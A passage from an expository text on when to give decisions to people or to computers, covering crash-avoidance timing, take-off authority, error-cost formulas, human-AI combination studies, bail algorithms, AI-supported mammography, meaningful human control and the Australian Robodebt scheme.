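A person could not trigger an airbag in time, however the figures were adjusted. In a crash at 50 km/h, an unbelted driver keeps moving forward at about 14 metres per second. If the car stopped dead, the driver would cover the 40 centimetres to the steering wheel in 0.03 seconds. The car's front crumples, which lengthens this time a little, but it is still far shorter than the 1.5 seconds a person needs to act.

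Emergency braking is a closer call, since a driver sometimes has time to act and sometimes doesn't. A car that detects danger ahead can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two using probabilities. Toshiyuki Inagaki is a Japanese risk engineer, and Thomas Sheridan is the co-author of the ten-level scale. In their model, the computer has to detect the danger and also detect that the driver is not yet braking. A warning then works only if the driver responds to it:

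P(warning prevents crash) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

P(braking prevents crash) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Suppose the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of cases of inaction, and 70 per cent of drivers respond in time. The warning would then prevent 66 per cent of crashes and automatic braking 94 per cent. In this calculation, braking can never prevent fewer crashes than the warning, because the share of drivers who respond in time cannot exceed 100 per cent. The calculation is correct only if the brakes always prevent the crash once the computer has applied them, which would not be true if the lorry came into view at 50 metres.

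With the same sensors, a warning system and an automatic braking system react equally often to dangers that don't exist. A false warning is annoying and may teach drivers to distrust the system, but false braking can cause a rear-end crash. The computer can reduce these errors by collecting more data and acting at the last possible moment. Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning, which must leave the driver time to react. At 100 km/h, the warning has to sound about 42 metres earlier, when the evidence of danger is weaker. A car with both systems can warn early, since a false warning does little harm, and brake only when the evidence is stronger.

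Inagaki and two other colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008. Warnings did not prevent enough crashes when drivers disregarded them, and drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept a computer that blocked the steering when they tried to move into the path of a faster car, although this also prevented more crashes than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a computer that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest making the steering wheel stiffer, so that a driver who is sure can still turn it. In these experiments the simulated computer never made a mistake, so the results probably make automatic braking look better than it is.

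Designers of fighter aircraft chose a similar arrangement for pilots about to fly into the ground. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system first warns the pilot to pull up. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale. Level 5 requires the person's approval, which a pilot who had blacked out in a tight turn could not give.

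A person may have enough time to act but lack the skill, as automatic landing shows. If a pilot collapses, the aircraft may have fuel for another hour but nobody else on board who can fly it. Garmin Autoland, a system for small aircraft, takes over in such cases. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that on one model, passengers can switch it on from several places in the cabin. A passenger with no training can therefore notice that the pilot is unconscious and press a button, and the computer does the flying.

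Regulators first certified Autoland in 2020 (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded. One success is encouraging but is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. Most of the evidence for Autoland therefore has to come from testing.

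People sometimes manage without such a system. In 2024 a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on the official investigation. A designer cannot rely on this, because another passenger may be less capable or too frightened to try.

### An engine failure near take-off speed

In all these cases, either the person or the computer has final authority throughout. Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns a decision in which he thinks authority should pass from one to the other within seconds.

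If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot's response depends on a speed called V1. Below V1, the rule is to stop. Above it, the pilot must take off on the remaining engines and come back to land, because too little runway may be left to stop. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, make sense of it, decide and begin to stop. At 140 knots, a plausible V1 for an airliner, the aircraft travels about 72 metres each second.

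The alert may also be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine, and a pilot with time to look at the other instruments might recognise the difference. Inagaki built a probability model that includes false alerts, the pilot's misunderstandings and hesitation, and the different harms of wrong and late decisions. He used it to compare the expected loss, which is the average harm weighted by its probability, when the pilot is in charge and when the computer is.

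A simplified version shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose 5 per cent of alerts are false, the computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1, and an unnecessary stop is as harmful as a late one. The computer's decision is then harmful after 5 per cent of alerts. Far below V1, a pilot has time to check and might decide wrongly or too late after only 1 per cent of alerts, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, that figure might rise to 20 per cent, so the computer should decide. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Inagaki's result. He proved that, under his model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it well below V1, the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate, and the choice in between depends on the circumstances.

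Designers could try to keep the decision with the pilot by helping the pilot decide faster. A conventional display reports an engine failure, and the pilot must work out from the current speed whether to stop or go. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort". This display was more effective than the conventional one, but decisions were still less accurate than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

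This conflicts with the principle, held by many aviation researchers, that a human operator must always have final authority. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority brings responsibility, and that it may be wrong to blame someone for an accident that left them no time to act. They have a good point, since a pilot with one second and an ambiguous alert has authority only in name. However, a proof about a model does not show where on a real runway the computer should take over. That depends on how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate, which someone would have to measure for each aircraft. Pilots would also have to know at every moment whether they or the computer was in charge.

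### When the computer is fast but wrong

The main objection to automating a task because people have too little time to act is that they will also have too little time to correct the computer's mistakes. For example, a computer may brake a car on a motorway when there is no hazard, and the driver behind must then react in time. If both cars brake equally hard from 100 km/h to a standstill, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of at least 42 metres. If that driver is following one second behind, the gap is only 28 metres and the cars will collide.

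The objection is correct, but people still can't be relied on for a task they don't have time to do. The time test doesn't establish that the computer is good enough, which is why the 1983 procedure has separate steps for deciding whether automation is mandatory and whether it is feasible.

Nuclear regulators require a lot of evidence on the second question. WENRA requires a reactor to have at least two different kinds of shutdown systems. One of them must be able to stop the chain reaction within four to six seconds, even if one of its components fails. Experts independent of the designers and suppliers must assess any computer in the protection system. If they cannot show with high confidence that it is sound, the plant also needs a different kind of backup.

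A reactor's automatic action also usually leads to a safe state, which is often not true in cars and aircraft. An unnecessary shutdown loses the owner some electricity, and an unnecessary stop delays the crane driver by a few minutes, but stopping an airliner above V1 may send it off the end of the runway. The more dangerous the automatic action is when nothing is wrong, the more accurate the computer has to be before a designer can justify giving it control.

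If neither the person nor the computer is good enough, the designer can still allow more time to act, for example with a bigger water tank for a reactor or a lower speed for a car. At 80 km/h, the driver who saw the lorry 80 metres ahead would travel 33 metres while reacting and 35 while braking, and would stop 11 metres short of it without help from a computer.

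## Comparing the errors of the person, the computer and the two together

When a person and a computer both have time to act, the designer can choose between them by comparing their mistakes. Either can fail to act on a real danger (a miss) or act when there is no danger (a false alarm). One may miss less often but raise more false alarms, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is better. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a rule that weighs each kind of mistake by how often it happens and how much harm it does.

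### The expected-value rule

Suppose the sensors on a chemical production line sometimes give an odd reading. A few of these readings come from a leak, and then the right response is to shut the line down. The others have harmless causes, such as damp in a cable. Let p be the chance that an odd reading comes from a leak, m the share of leaks that a candidate misses, and f the share of harmless readings that lead the candidate to shut the line down. The average loss per reading is then

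loss = p × [(1 − m) × L(leak, shutdown) + m × L(leak, no shutdown)] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × L(harmless, no shutdown) + f × L(harmless, shutdown)]

where each L is the loss from that outcome. Even a correct shutdown costs something, because the leak has begun and the line has stopped. But that much of the loss is the same whether a person or a computer is in charge, so it makes no difference to the choice. The designer can subtract it and count only the extra loss that a mistake adds to the correct response. That leaves a shorter formula:

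expected loss = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The designer works this out for each candidate and chooses the one with the lower figure. Suppose a missed leak costs 1,000,000 and a needless shutdown costs 1,000:

| | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss if p = 0.001 | 110 | 120 |
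| Expected loss if p = 0.002 | 210 | 140 |

If one odd reading in 1,000 comes from a leak, the person's misses cost an average of 100 per reading and false alarms cost 10, for a total of 110. The computer's misses cost 20 and its false alarms cost 100, for a total of 120. The person is therefore slightly better, despite missing five times as many leaks. If leaks are twice as common, the cost of misses doubles while the cost of false alarms barely changes, so the computer is clearly better, with a total of about 140 compared with the person's 210.

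The two candidates break even when

p ÷ (1 − p) = (difference in false-alarm rates ÷ difference in miss rates) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here that is (0.09 ÷ 0.08) × (1 ÷ 1,000), which puts p near 0.00112, meaning that about one odd reading in 890 is a leak. The designer needs only the ratio of the two costs, which is often easier to agree on than the price of an accident. If one candidate has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is better at every value of p, whatever the costs.

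Engineers can also change a computer's miss and false-alarm rates by changing how strong a signal it requires before it acts. Suppose a stricter setting raises the miss rate to 0.05 and cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.03. The computer's expected loss at p = 0.001 then falls to 80, below the person's 110. A fair comparison therefore uses the computer's best setting for the job, which may not be the one the supplier chose.

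### What the formula has no term for

An average counts one loss of 1,000,000 the same as a thousand losses of 1,000, but the owner of a company that a single accident could bankrupt would not. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a cautious owner might minimise the chance of a miss instead. That owner would choose the computer even at p = 0.001, because in 100,000 readings it would miss two leaks and the person would miss ten.

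Rare catastrophes can also make the estimated average cost wrong. Suppose that one missed leak in 1,000 causes an explosion costing a billion. This roughly doubles the average cost of a miss, to 2,000,000. At p = 0.001 the person's expected loss rises to 210 and the computer's to 140, so the computer becomes the better choice. Analysts who estimated the cost from a few dozen past leaks would probably have no explosion in their data.

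The error rates are uncertain for the same reason. A miss rate of 0.02 might mean that the computer missed one of 50 leaks in testing. A computer that really missed 10 per cent of leaks would still miss no more than one in 50 about three times in 100. Such a computer would be no better than the person at catching leaks and would raise ten times as many false alarms. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation with less favourable rates, and distrust any choice that depends on whether p is 0.0010 or 0.0012.

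The formula also adds the costs as if one party paid them all. If the plant's owner pays for every shutdown but only a tenth of the damage from a leak, and the neighbours bear the rest, the owner's expected loss at p = 0.002 is 30 with the person and 104 with the computer. The owner would choose the person, although the computer is better for everyone taken together.

The consequences of a mistake are just as lopsided for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Voters may blame a judge for a crime by someone the judge released, but the defendant bears most of the harm of needless detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned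 to their usual decisions, and misconduct before trial changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge can share the blame.

### Whether the two do better together

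The formula assesses the person and the computer separately, so it does not account for whether they make mistakes on the same cases. This matters when a designer considers using both. The chemical plant could shut the line down whenever either the person or the computer reports a leak. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 per cent of leaks (0.10 × 0.02), while at least one will raise a false alarm on 10.9 per cent of harmless readings. At p = 0.002 the pair's expected loss is 113, against 140 for the computer alone. But suppose the person misses every leak that the computer misses, because both rely on the same faulty sensor. The pair then misses 2 per cent of leaks, the same as the computer alone, and the person still adds false alarms. This raises the expected loss to 149, 9 more than with the computer alone.

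In practice, the computer usually gives advice and a person makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

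When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one team's experiments, combining people with an AI gave better results than the AI alone on one task and worse results on another, though the AI was equally accurate on both. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. If the mistakes on the reviews were unrelated, either the person or the AI would have been right on about 88 per cent of them, so participants would often have chosen the wrong answer when the right one was available. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse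 than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average in this analysis. People and AI together did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, although the gain on creative tasks (g = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results varied so much between experiments that the overall average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

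Most of those experiments used AI from before the spread of chatbots and other generative systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating analysis by the same group, found much the same pattern in later work. People working with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown. Fewer than one comparison in ten included the AI working alone, and without that result nobody can tell whether adding the person helped. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that most of what researchers know comes from comparing people alone with people using AI.

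*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the gloomy reading, attributing the poor results to too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since people who never find out which answers were right can't learn when to trust the computer. But practice may not be enough. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants saw the right answer after every statement and earned money for accuracy, yet they still gave the computer too little weight when its confidence was high. However, each participant judged only 30 or 40 statements, which is little experience compared with a career.

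### When a person overrules a better computer

Arithmetic explains much of the loss. In a task with two possible answers, each override replaces the computer's answer with the opposite one, so

change in accuracy = share of cases overruled × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Suppose the computer is right in 90 per cent of cases. A person who overrules it in 18 per cent of cases and is right in 40 per cent of those lowers accuracy to 86.4 per cent. A person who overrules it in 5 per cent of cases and is right in 70 per cent of those raises accuracy to 92 per cent. Overruling the computer raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases, which becomes harder as computers improve. A person who overruled this computer at random would be right 10 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the time if the computer were 99 per cent accurate.

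The best evidence on overrides in real decisions comes from American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended for release, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended for detention.

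A judge might overrule the algorithm just to release more people, which reflects policy rather than skill at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same share of defendants. The judges' choices increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

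This comparison required an estimate, because nobody knows whether the defendants a judge detained but the algorithm would have released would have missed a court date or committed a new crime. The court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the results of judges who released more people to estimate what the defendants detained by stricter judges would have done. Without this step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Several other methods gave similar results, so the finding is reasonably solid. However, it concerns only the prediction of misconduct, and whether a computer should decide on someone's liberty at all is also a moral and legal question.

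The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They differed in their use of private information, which the person has and the computer doesn't. Each judge had a report with details that the algorithm left out, such as a defendant's homelessness or signs of mental illness.

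To test whether such details helped, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions using only the first algorithm's inputs. The skilled judges made better decisions than the second algorithm predicted, so the other information they used helped them. The less skilled judges made worse decisions than predicted, so for them the extra information was mostly noise. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey about setting cash bail, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

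It is therefore worth letting a person override the computer when they have relevant information that the computer doesn't have and can interpret it correctly. For example, an engineer at the chemical plant has a good reason to ignore an odd reading if they know that a contractor is washing down the line. Knowing that the last three odd readings were harmless doesn't justify an override, because the computer's records already contain that information.

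A court could let only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify them. The skilled judges resembled the rest in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Ranking judges by results takes hundreds of cases and the kind of estimate described above. If the useful private information can be recorded, adding it to the algorithm may be easier.

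### Routing cases by confidence

Another way to avoid bad overrides is to decide beforehand which cases people will see. Under routing, the computer decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. The designer then compares errors at each level of confidence, rather than once for the whole task, as under Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to set the boundaries. In 2024 they asked about 1,500 members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement the participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, which worked without internet access. The researchers had adjusted these scores so that, for example, 70 per cent of the statements with a score of 0.7 were true. If the score is x, the computer alone will be right with probability x when it answers "true"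 and 1 − x when it answers "false", so its accuracy is the larger of the two. The researchers measured how often people were right at each score, which they called V(x). The rule for routing is then simple:

let the computer decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise ask a person

At a score of 0.5 the computer could only guess, while people were right 62 per cent of the time, since they could search for the answer. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people did worse than if they had just copied the computer. So the computer should decide in those two ranges and people should decide in between. The researchers then tested this with new participants, who each judged 40 statements:

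| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the computer's score | 72.3% |
| Computer alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, with the score hidden from people | 74.7% |
| Routing, with the score shown to people | 74.9% |

Routing beat both the computer alone and people with the computer's advice. The difference between showing and hiding the score was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the benefit came from sending each statement to the right decision-maker, rather than from people and the computer working on it together. Routing also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

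The participants were too sure of themselves. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised the accuracy of people who saw the score by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the computer would have added only 0.1. But an earlier study found that professional radiologists judged their own skill well and trusted the computer too little. Training that helps one group may therefore do little for the other, but routing can help both because it doesn't rely on people weighing the advice correctly.

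Better computers leave less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues combined their 2024 measurements of people with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which could search the web. The model alone was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements. Routing would send 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. If people saw the model's score but made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The same calculation with GPT-4o had shown a slight benefit from giving people the final say, so a better model can make this arrangement clearly less accurate than the model alone, even if the people don't change.

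These are predictions, because nobody repeated the experiment with the newer model. The model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 per cent, because the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked. Professional fact-checkers would no doubt have contributed more than these participants, who, working alone, did only slightly better than someone who answered "true" every time (about 65 per cent).

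The boundaries of 0.33 and 0.69 are also based on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. At the chemical plant, when a reading has a 1 per cent chance of being a leak, keeping the line running costs 10,000 on average and stopping it costs 990. The computer should therefore shut the line down even when it calculates a 99 per cent chance that there is no leak. The difficult cases worth sending to a person are those with a leak probability near 0.1 per cent, where the two expected costs are about equal.

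A more serious weakness is that nobody checks the cases in which the computer is confident but wrong. Routing depends on accurate confidence scores, and scores adjusted on old cases may be wrong for new ones. If a plant starts using a chemical that its sensors have never measured, the computer may report high confidence in readings it misinterprets. A designer can reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases, and by readjusting the scores when the results drift.

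### Dividing the reading of mammograms

In a more cautious form of routing, used in Swedish breast screening, the computer determines how many people look at each case, but at least one person always does. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to either this double reading or reading with AI.

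In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. Readers examined the image before switching the marks on, which gave them a chance to form their own view, although they could see the risk score from the start. They had instructions to call back every woman in the top 1 per cent for risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which received the standard double reading instead.

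If one radiologist reads nine-tenths of the examinations and two read the rest, the number of readings should be 45 per cent lower than if two radiologists read them all. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a fall of 44.2 per cent. Despite this, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Almost the same number of women were called back and found not to have cancer, 772 with AI and 765 without.

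*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the final results. It adds the misses, called interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, so the miss rate was 19.5 per cent rather than 26.2. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a clear result. Because screening with AI had fewer misses and no more false alarms, it is the better choice under the expected-value rule, however bad each kind of mistake is.

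The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit of AI, though. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates of interval cancer (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without) imply only about 11 fewer such cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, since 53 of the 76 were invasive. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and for those women the detection was itself a harmful mistake.

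Studies in Germany and Denmark had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, with slightly fewer women called back. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Neither study assigned women at random, so the Swedish trial is stronger evidence.

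The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, and combinations usually do better than people alone. It had no group in which the AI read alone, and it tested the risk scores, the marks and the call-back instruction as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the AI had cleared every examination below that score without a radiologist, it would have missed the other 10 to 13 per cent. Clearing only the lowest scores would miss fewer cancers, but a screening programme would need another trial to find out how many.

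## Deciding which tasks to reserve for people

Comparing the errors of people and computers works when people agree on what counts as a mistake and care only about the result. Breast screening roughly meets these conditions, because everyone wants to find dangerous cancers without alarming healthy women. Playing the piano, choosing between two treatments and deciding who should lose a welfare payment do not, so a designer may have to leave such tasks to people even when a computer would make fewer mistakes.

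There are four main reasons to reserve a task for people. The activity may be worth doing for its own sake, its goal may be disputed or personal, someone may have to answer for the decision, or the computer may face a situation it hasn't been tested in. Each reason has its own test for whether it applies and often leads to a different design.

### The doing is the point

In activities such as baking and piano playing, Shneiderman writes, "the goal is in the doing". A task like this should stay with a person if they would feel they had lost something when a machine delivered a perfect result for free. A pianist gains little from a player piano that performs a sonata flawlessly, but a restaurant owner who wants background music might be delighted with one.

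As that example suggests, the answer depends on the person as well as the task, so a designer should usually let the user choose. Someone who bakes for pleasure may want to knead the dough by hand but leave the oven temperature to a thermostat.

Learning also passes this test, because a school exercise is meant to build the student's ability rather than produce an answer. A calculator defeats the purpose of a lesson in long division but helps in a physics lesson, where division is only one step in solving a problem.

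### The goal is disputed or personal

People should keep a decision for themselves when two well-informed people who agreed on every fact and forecast might still choose differently. Suppose one treatment would give a patient about 14 more months of life, and another about 10 months with much less nausea. A computer may estimate those figures better than any doctor, but the patient should make the choice, because no estimate can show how much nausea a month of life is worth.

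Public decisions can also combine a prediction with a value judgment. An algorithm may predict which defendants will miss a court date, but how many to release depends on how a society weighs liberty against safety. Once people have settled such a question, a computer can often apply the answer. *Human-controllable AI* argues that society, not programmers alone, should decide how a self-driving car ranks the safety of passengers and pedestrians. The car then has to apply that ranking by itself, because there is no time to consult the public during a crash.

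A computer might also learn to predict what a patient would choose. A good guess is enough for a music playlist because the listener can skip a song, but even a correct prediction about surgery is not consent, and many patients work out what they want only by weighing the options. The prediction would be more useful if the patient were unconscious, because relatives and doctors have to guess anyway.

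### Someone must answer for the decision

People who lose a job, a benefit or their liberty can reasonably ask why, and ask someone to reconsider. The designer has automated too much if those affected can't find a person who has to explain the decision and has the power to reverse it.

A person doesn't always need to make the original decision. A speed camera can measure a car's speed and issue a fine. But someone fined for a car they sold a week earlier needs an official who can look at the sale papers and cancel the fine, so the appeal is the task to reserve for a person.

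Appeals are a weaker protection when the harm is quick or severe. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that appeals require people to seek help after the damage has begun, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. An official should therefore make the initial decision about whether to evict or detain someone.

Someone would still have to answer for a computer's rulings, even if it assessed the sale papers as well as an official does. The computer has no job or reputation to lose, and an apology from it would mean little.

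### The situation is new to the computer

So the designer asks whether anyone has tested the computer on similar cases and knows the results. If engineers have tested a pain pump only on adults, the answer for a small child is no. But the nurse may also lack experience with small children. As with overrides, giving the task to a person helps only if that person has an advantage over the computer, such as wider knowledge, a specialist to call or the option of waiting.

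This reason weakens as AI improves. Developers test their systems on more kinds of cases, and newer systems handle untested cases better. This is partly why better models leave fewer statements for people to fact-check. People also make the world easier for machines. Shneiderman gives the example of elevators, whose standard shafts let designers automate more of the work.

The other three reasons don't depend on accuracy. A better chess program has not made chess less enjoyable to play, and a better forecast of survival doesn't tell a patient how to live. Green's advice to governments separates the two issues by asking how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

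| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |

Improving the algorithm moves a decision up a row but never across a column. A decision can change columns if a legislature replaces a vague standard with an exact rule, or if the public comes to accept a machine's ruling, as tennis players have largely done with electronic line calls. The first three reasons are therefore more durable than the fourth, but they may not be permanent.

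### Meaningful human control

Someone who has to answer for a computer's decisions needs some real control over them, usually called meaningful human control. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments liked the phrase but had not agreed on a definition.

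The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed defining such control by two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate this with a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to do well, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

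The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, despite everyone's good intentions, because no one person meets both requirements.

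Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but controls very little. A cardiologist who understands a pacemaker and sets it for a particular patient controls it in the relevant sense, even though the device then acts alone. *Human-controllable AI* does require a final human decision in every high-risk operation, which would again rule out pacemakers. The 2018 definition is more useful for designers, and it also lets them change the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still meet the conditions in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

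Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge two limits to the definition. First, meaningful control does not make an action good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon, and is guilty because of that control. Second, the definition leaves open whose reasons the system should track, which matters a great deal when a government automates its own decisions.

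### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. A computer compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings people had declared to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly across the year.

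Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars by working for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly declared no earnings. Averaging that income over the year puts 1,000 dollars in each of its 26 fortnights. The student seems to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits and to owe a debt for it.

Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016 an online system did the comparison, calculated the debt and sent the demand, and recipients had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with years-old payslips. The new system started up to 20,000 reviews a week, compared with about 20,000 a year previously.

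A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from more than 430,000 people. The commission described fear, shame and financial hardship among people who had done nothing wrong. Two mothers testified about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

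Government lawyers warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against debts calculated by averaging. They could not stop the scheme, however, and the department accepted their rulings only for the people who had appealed and kept sending demands to everyone else.

Robodebt failed the tracking condition if the relevant reason was to recover money that people really owed, because the student would have received the same demand whether or not they had lied. But the scheme did respond to another human reason, the government's wish to save money. We can therefore use the philosophers' definition to condemn the scheme only if we also assume that the law and the recipients' interests matter more than the savings. That assumption is easy to defend here, but in other cases it may be the main point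 in dispute.

Having staff approve debts again would not have been enough to prevent false ones. In the scheme's first year, before the online system, staff handled the reviews and still used averaging, which produced false debts. Automation allowed the same faulty rule to reach far more people.

### What the law requires

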